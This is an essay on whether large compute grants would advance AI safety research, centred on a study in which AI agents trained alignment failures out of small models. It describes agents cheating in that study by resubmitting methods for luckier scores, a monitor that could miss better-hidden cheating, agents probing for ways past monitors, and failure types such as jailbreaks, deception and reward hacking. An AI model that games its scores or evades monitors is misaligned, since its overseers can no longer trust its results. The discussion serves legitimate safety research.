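| Stage | Total | For computing and running the method | For staff and other costs | Example of what the team must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million | Safety improves as spending rises |
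| Second | $14 million | $10 million | $4 million | Four more results with little or no slowdown |
| Third | $108 million | $100 million | $8 million | Published methods that others can reproduce |

At $2.75 per hour, $100 million would rent about 36 million H100-hours, three times what NAIRR's five systems with H100-class chips could deliver in a year. But much of the money would probably go to tokens from companies' models.

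Hobbhahn thinks the most obvious use of more computing is training AI monitors to catch other AI systems misbehaving. Researchers could collect millions of records of agents at work and insert faults for the monitor to find. Some agents could then look for ways past the monitor while others improved it. He would also fund agents that invent realistic safety tests or search a model's internals for signs of misalignment. He is less sure about automating conceptual research, because he thinks current models are bad at coming up with good ideas. Hobbhahn has an interest in the proposal because his organisation, Apollo, is building a monitoring product and could apply for such a grant.

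The plan depends on a reliable measure of safety. A team that gets more money when a score rises has a reason to raise the score in ways that don't make anything safer, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Hobbhahn suggests, as one measure, counting the seriously misaligned "features" that agents find inside a model. A commenter on his post pointed out that even a well-behaved model needs internal features for recognising bad behaviour, so a high count might mean very little. Hobbhahn accepts that this kind of failure is possible and says funders should probably stop the programme if it happens. If they noticed before the third stage, they would have spent $19 million instead of $127 million.

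### The automated-researcher study

The best evidence that computing can replace some researchers' time comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could train common faults out of open-weight models with about 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. A version on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

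| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with a user | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised to get past its safeguards | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful steps to gain an unnecessary advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
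| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
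| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and had about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU to train the model. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their results. They weren't allowed to copy a stronger model's answers or train on the test questions, and another copy of Claude checked their code.

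The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

Share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model whose score rose from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks for each failure using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark does not improve. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

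The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the improvements persisted in tests with Petri, an open-source tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

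For comparison, the team recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, all of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six people's ideas averaged 20%. But this compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea. Anthropic also says the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which suggests that proposal closed around two-thirds of the gap.

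Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents could test an idea, see its score and try again, about 150 times, while the people had to submit theirs untested. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The team also notes that researchers at leading companies might have done better, since they have more time, resources and incentive. The team concludes that agents can find promising methods for people to refine.

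In a later test closer to real model development, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 try to correct all ten failures together in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet was trying to improve the Opus model's Petri score, and the researchers used Petri again for the final comparison. In the main experiments, Petri had been a separate test. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

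### What a larger budget would add

These searches were cheap. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 at the study's rate of $4 an hour each. The 150 training runs took 75 GPU-hours, which would cost $450 even at $6 an hour. If scoring and monitoring doubled the total, one search would still cost less than $3,000. Hobbhahn's $100 million would pay for more than 33,000 such searches, far more than the number of safety problems with good benchmarks. The study is much better evidence for spending thousands of dollars on each problem than for spending $100 million in total.

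In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded from an earlier experiment with agents that designing evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck, in place of proposing and testing ideas. Some of Hobbhahn's money would go towards building evaluations, which seems a better use of a large budget than running more searches on the existing ones, but somebody would still have to check that the new evaluations measured the right thing.

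Many alignment problems have no clear way to score a solution. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that automated research on such problems could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Even if no agent was trying to sabotage the work, these errors could leave developers confident in a misaligned model. More computing would produce more of this research without making it easier to check.

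Agents can also cheat, and Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted. The monitor used to detect cheating relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, so it might miss cheating by a model that was better at hiding it.

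### Are people or ideas scarcer than computing?

Wen and colleagues think human researchers are the bottleneck because there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They see this as a reason to spend more on computing, since AI agents can do some of the work.

Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving sees a shortage of people who can judge proposals. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from May 2026, he estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit unused for another year. He expected his organisation to move about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, yet it had closed a call for proposals because its staff were busy finding founders for new projects. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, also cites limited evaluation capacity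 in its *Grant Program*, and considers only researchers nominated by experts.

Large grants for computing could ease this shortage, because assessing one proposal for $100 million should take less time than assessing a hundred for $1 million. But someone would have to decide at each stage whether a rising score still meant greater safety. Another commenter on Hobbhahn's post thought that automation grants would take grantmakers' time away from other projects.

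Mentors are also scarce. *How to turn money into AI safety?*, an older essay, recommends training programmes of two to five years at research organisations, and argues that researchers are much better value than a larger facilities budget. If Hobbhahn is right about the next two or three years, many of those trainees would finish too late. A funder who expects slower progress has more reason to train people, who can keep working on the problem for decades.

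One of the essay's commenters, John, argues that the field doesn't understand alignment well enough to divide it into problems that many teams could work on. He thinks a modest increase in funding would still help, but that very large sums would mostly encourage people to impress funders. The August study's results partly counter this argument. Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. Good ideas may therefore not be scarce when researchers can use a benchmark to sort them. But John is concerned with problems that nobody yet knows how to turn into a benchmark, which the study didn't test.

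### Do results from small models carry over?

Ellen Zegura argues for giving many researchers machines just below the top level. Her case depends partly on whether findings from smaller models apply to larger ones.

In the August study, the selected methods generally still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of those the agents had used. The largest models the agents used had 7 billion parameters, so the larger ones had at most about 33 billion, roughly a thirtieth of the size of the largest models with published parameter counts.

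A method from the earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues didn't carry over. They studied "weak-to-strong supervision", in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one, much as people might have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured how much of the difference between the two models the training recovered:

Gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible student's score − teacher's score)

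The best possible student is the same strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60 and the best possible student 80, a student that scored 70 would have recovered half the gap.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine AI agents recovered 97% in five days for about $18,000, using a student model with 4 billion parameters and a teacher with half a billion. The best method recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. Another method worked on mathematics but made coding worse.

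Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic describes this method as the most effective, although the 78% of the gap it recovered in the small-model experiment was not the highest result. The team suspects that its way of getting the larger model's judgements was too simple. It also tried only one idea, so the result doesn't show how often methods that work on small models fail on larger ones.

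Even so, it is a good reason to test promising methods on large models before relying on them. Such tests don't necessarily require an expensive pre-training run. Wen and colleagues, for example, used a model that Anthropic had already trained.

### Does access matter more?

Few outside researchers could have run that test, however much computing they had, because it required the kind of deeper access that Charnock and colleagues want companies to give. A commenter asked Hobbhahn what an independent team could offer that a team inside Anthropic or OpenAI could not, since the company team would have better models and plenty of computing.

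One advantage of outside research is its independence from the company whose models it tests. Outside teams can also do a lot without special access. The main experiments in the August study used open-weight models and agents that outsiders can pay to use, and Anthropic has released the code. A university group could repeat one search for a few thousand dollars. But only Anthropic could arrange the experiment on the unfinished Claude Opus 4.8, and that experiment is the most relevant to how companies train their models.

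### Could large experiments make AI more dangerous?

Hobbhahn acknowledges that better automated alignment research might also improve AI's ability to do other research. He still thinks the work is worth trying, because most leading companies' alignment plans depend on automated research and somebody will have to do it eventually. He would expect grant recipients to be careful about what they publish, and to stop if the work helped capabilities more than alignment.

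Safety grants have already paid for more capable agents. According to the Nonlinear Library, a podcast that reads out forum posts, grants for safety benchmarks also supported OpenDevin, an open-source agent that writes software. Max Nadeau, speaking for the funder, said that testing what models can do sometimes requires building a capable agent, but that he expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

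The objection is weaker for experiments such as training an extra model with dangerous material removed, because companies would learn little from them about making models more capable. An automated research system is riskier because its agents will try to raise whatever score they are given, so somebody could replace the safety benchmarks with tests of general ability. A $100 million grant is tiny compared with what the largest companies spend on AI, so the main danger is that those companies copy the method. Requiring recipients to publish, as Hobbhahn proposes, helps other safety researchers but makes copying easier.

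### What else the money could do

Muehlhauser wants to create dozens of new projects, including a credible scorecard for AI companies, more independent auditors and better ways to monitor models' reasoning. None of these obviously needs a huge training run. Within automated research, *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* prioritises developing theory that could lead to provably aligned systems, rather than only automating small experimental improvements.

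Smaller projects have missed out for lack of money. The Long-Term Future Fund mainly supports individuals and new projects. In 2023 it held back about 40% of the grants that met its usual standard because it was unsure of its future funding, according to *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*. Such grants usually range from $5,000 to $200,000, so $10 million would pay for at least 50 of them.

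It is harder to tell how often funders reject projects because of computing costs. The AI Security Institute turned down more than 740 applications to the Alignment Project without publishing a breakdown of the reasons. Some may have asked for too much computing, and others may have had weak ideas or teams. A funder that recorded how many otherwise good proposals it rejected because of computing costs would provide much better evidence than surveys of what researchers want.

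### One $10 million run or ten $1 million grants?

At $2.75 per hour, $10 million buys about 3.6 million H100-hours. That is roughly four-fifths of what the 70-billion-parameter example needs, even without a control. A team could instead train an altered model and a control on about 6 trillion tokens each, but it couldn't repeat either run.

With indirect costs of 10%, each of ten teams with $1 million could spend a sixth of its research money on computing and have about $758,000 left for salaries and other expenses. This would buy each team 55,000 H100-hours of computing, enough to pre-train three models like those in *Deep Ignorance*.

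A funder would prefer the single run only if it believed that smaller models can't answer the question and that one run would give a clear answer without repeats. The answer would also have to matter to developers, because a result that no company would act on isn't worth $10 million, however interesting it is.

The funder would also have to expect more from the run than from all ten grants. Suppose the run has a 50% chance of success and each grant has a 20% chance. On average, two of the ten grants would succeed, so a successful run would have to be worth more than four times as much as a successful grant. The grants are also less risky, because the chance that at least one succeeds is 89% if their results are independent.

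Sharing the trained models would strengthen the case for the large run. If 50 research groups used them, the cost would be $200,000 per group, and some could study questions that the original team hadn't considered. The funder would have to weigh this against the risk of releasing a more capable model to everyone.

Ten smaller grants are the better choice for most questions today. The August study shows that agents can do useful research with very little computing, and there is little evidence yet on which findings no longer hold in much larger models. The large run is more attractive to a funder who expects very powerful AI within two or three years and has a specific question that only a large model can answer. Even then, it makes sense to spend about $162,000 on a pair of 7-billion-parameter models first, to find mistakes in the experiment before spending $10 million on the large run.
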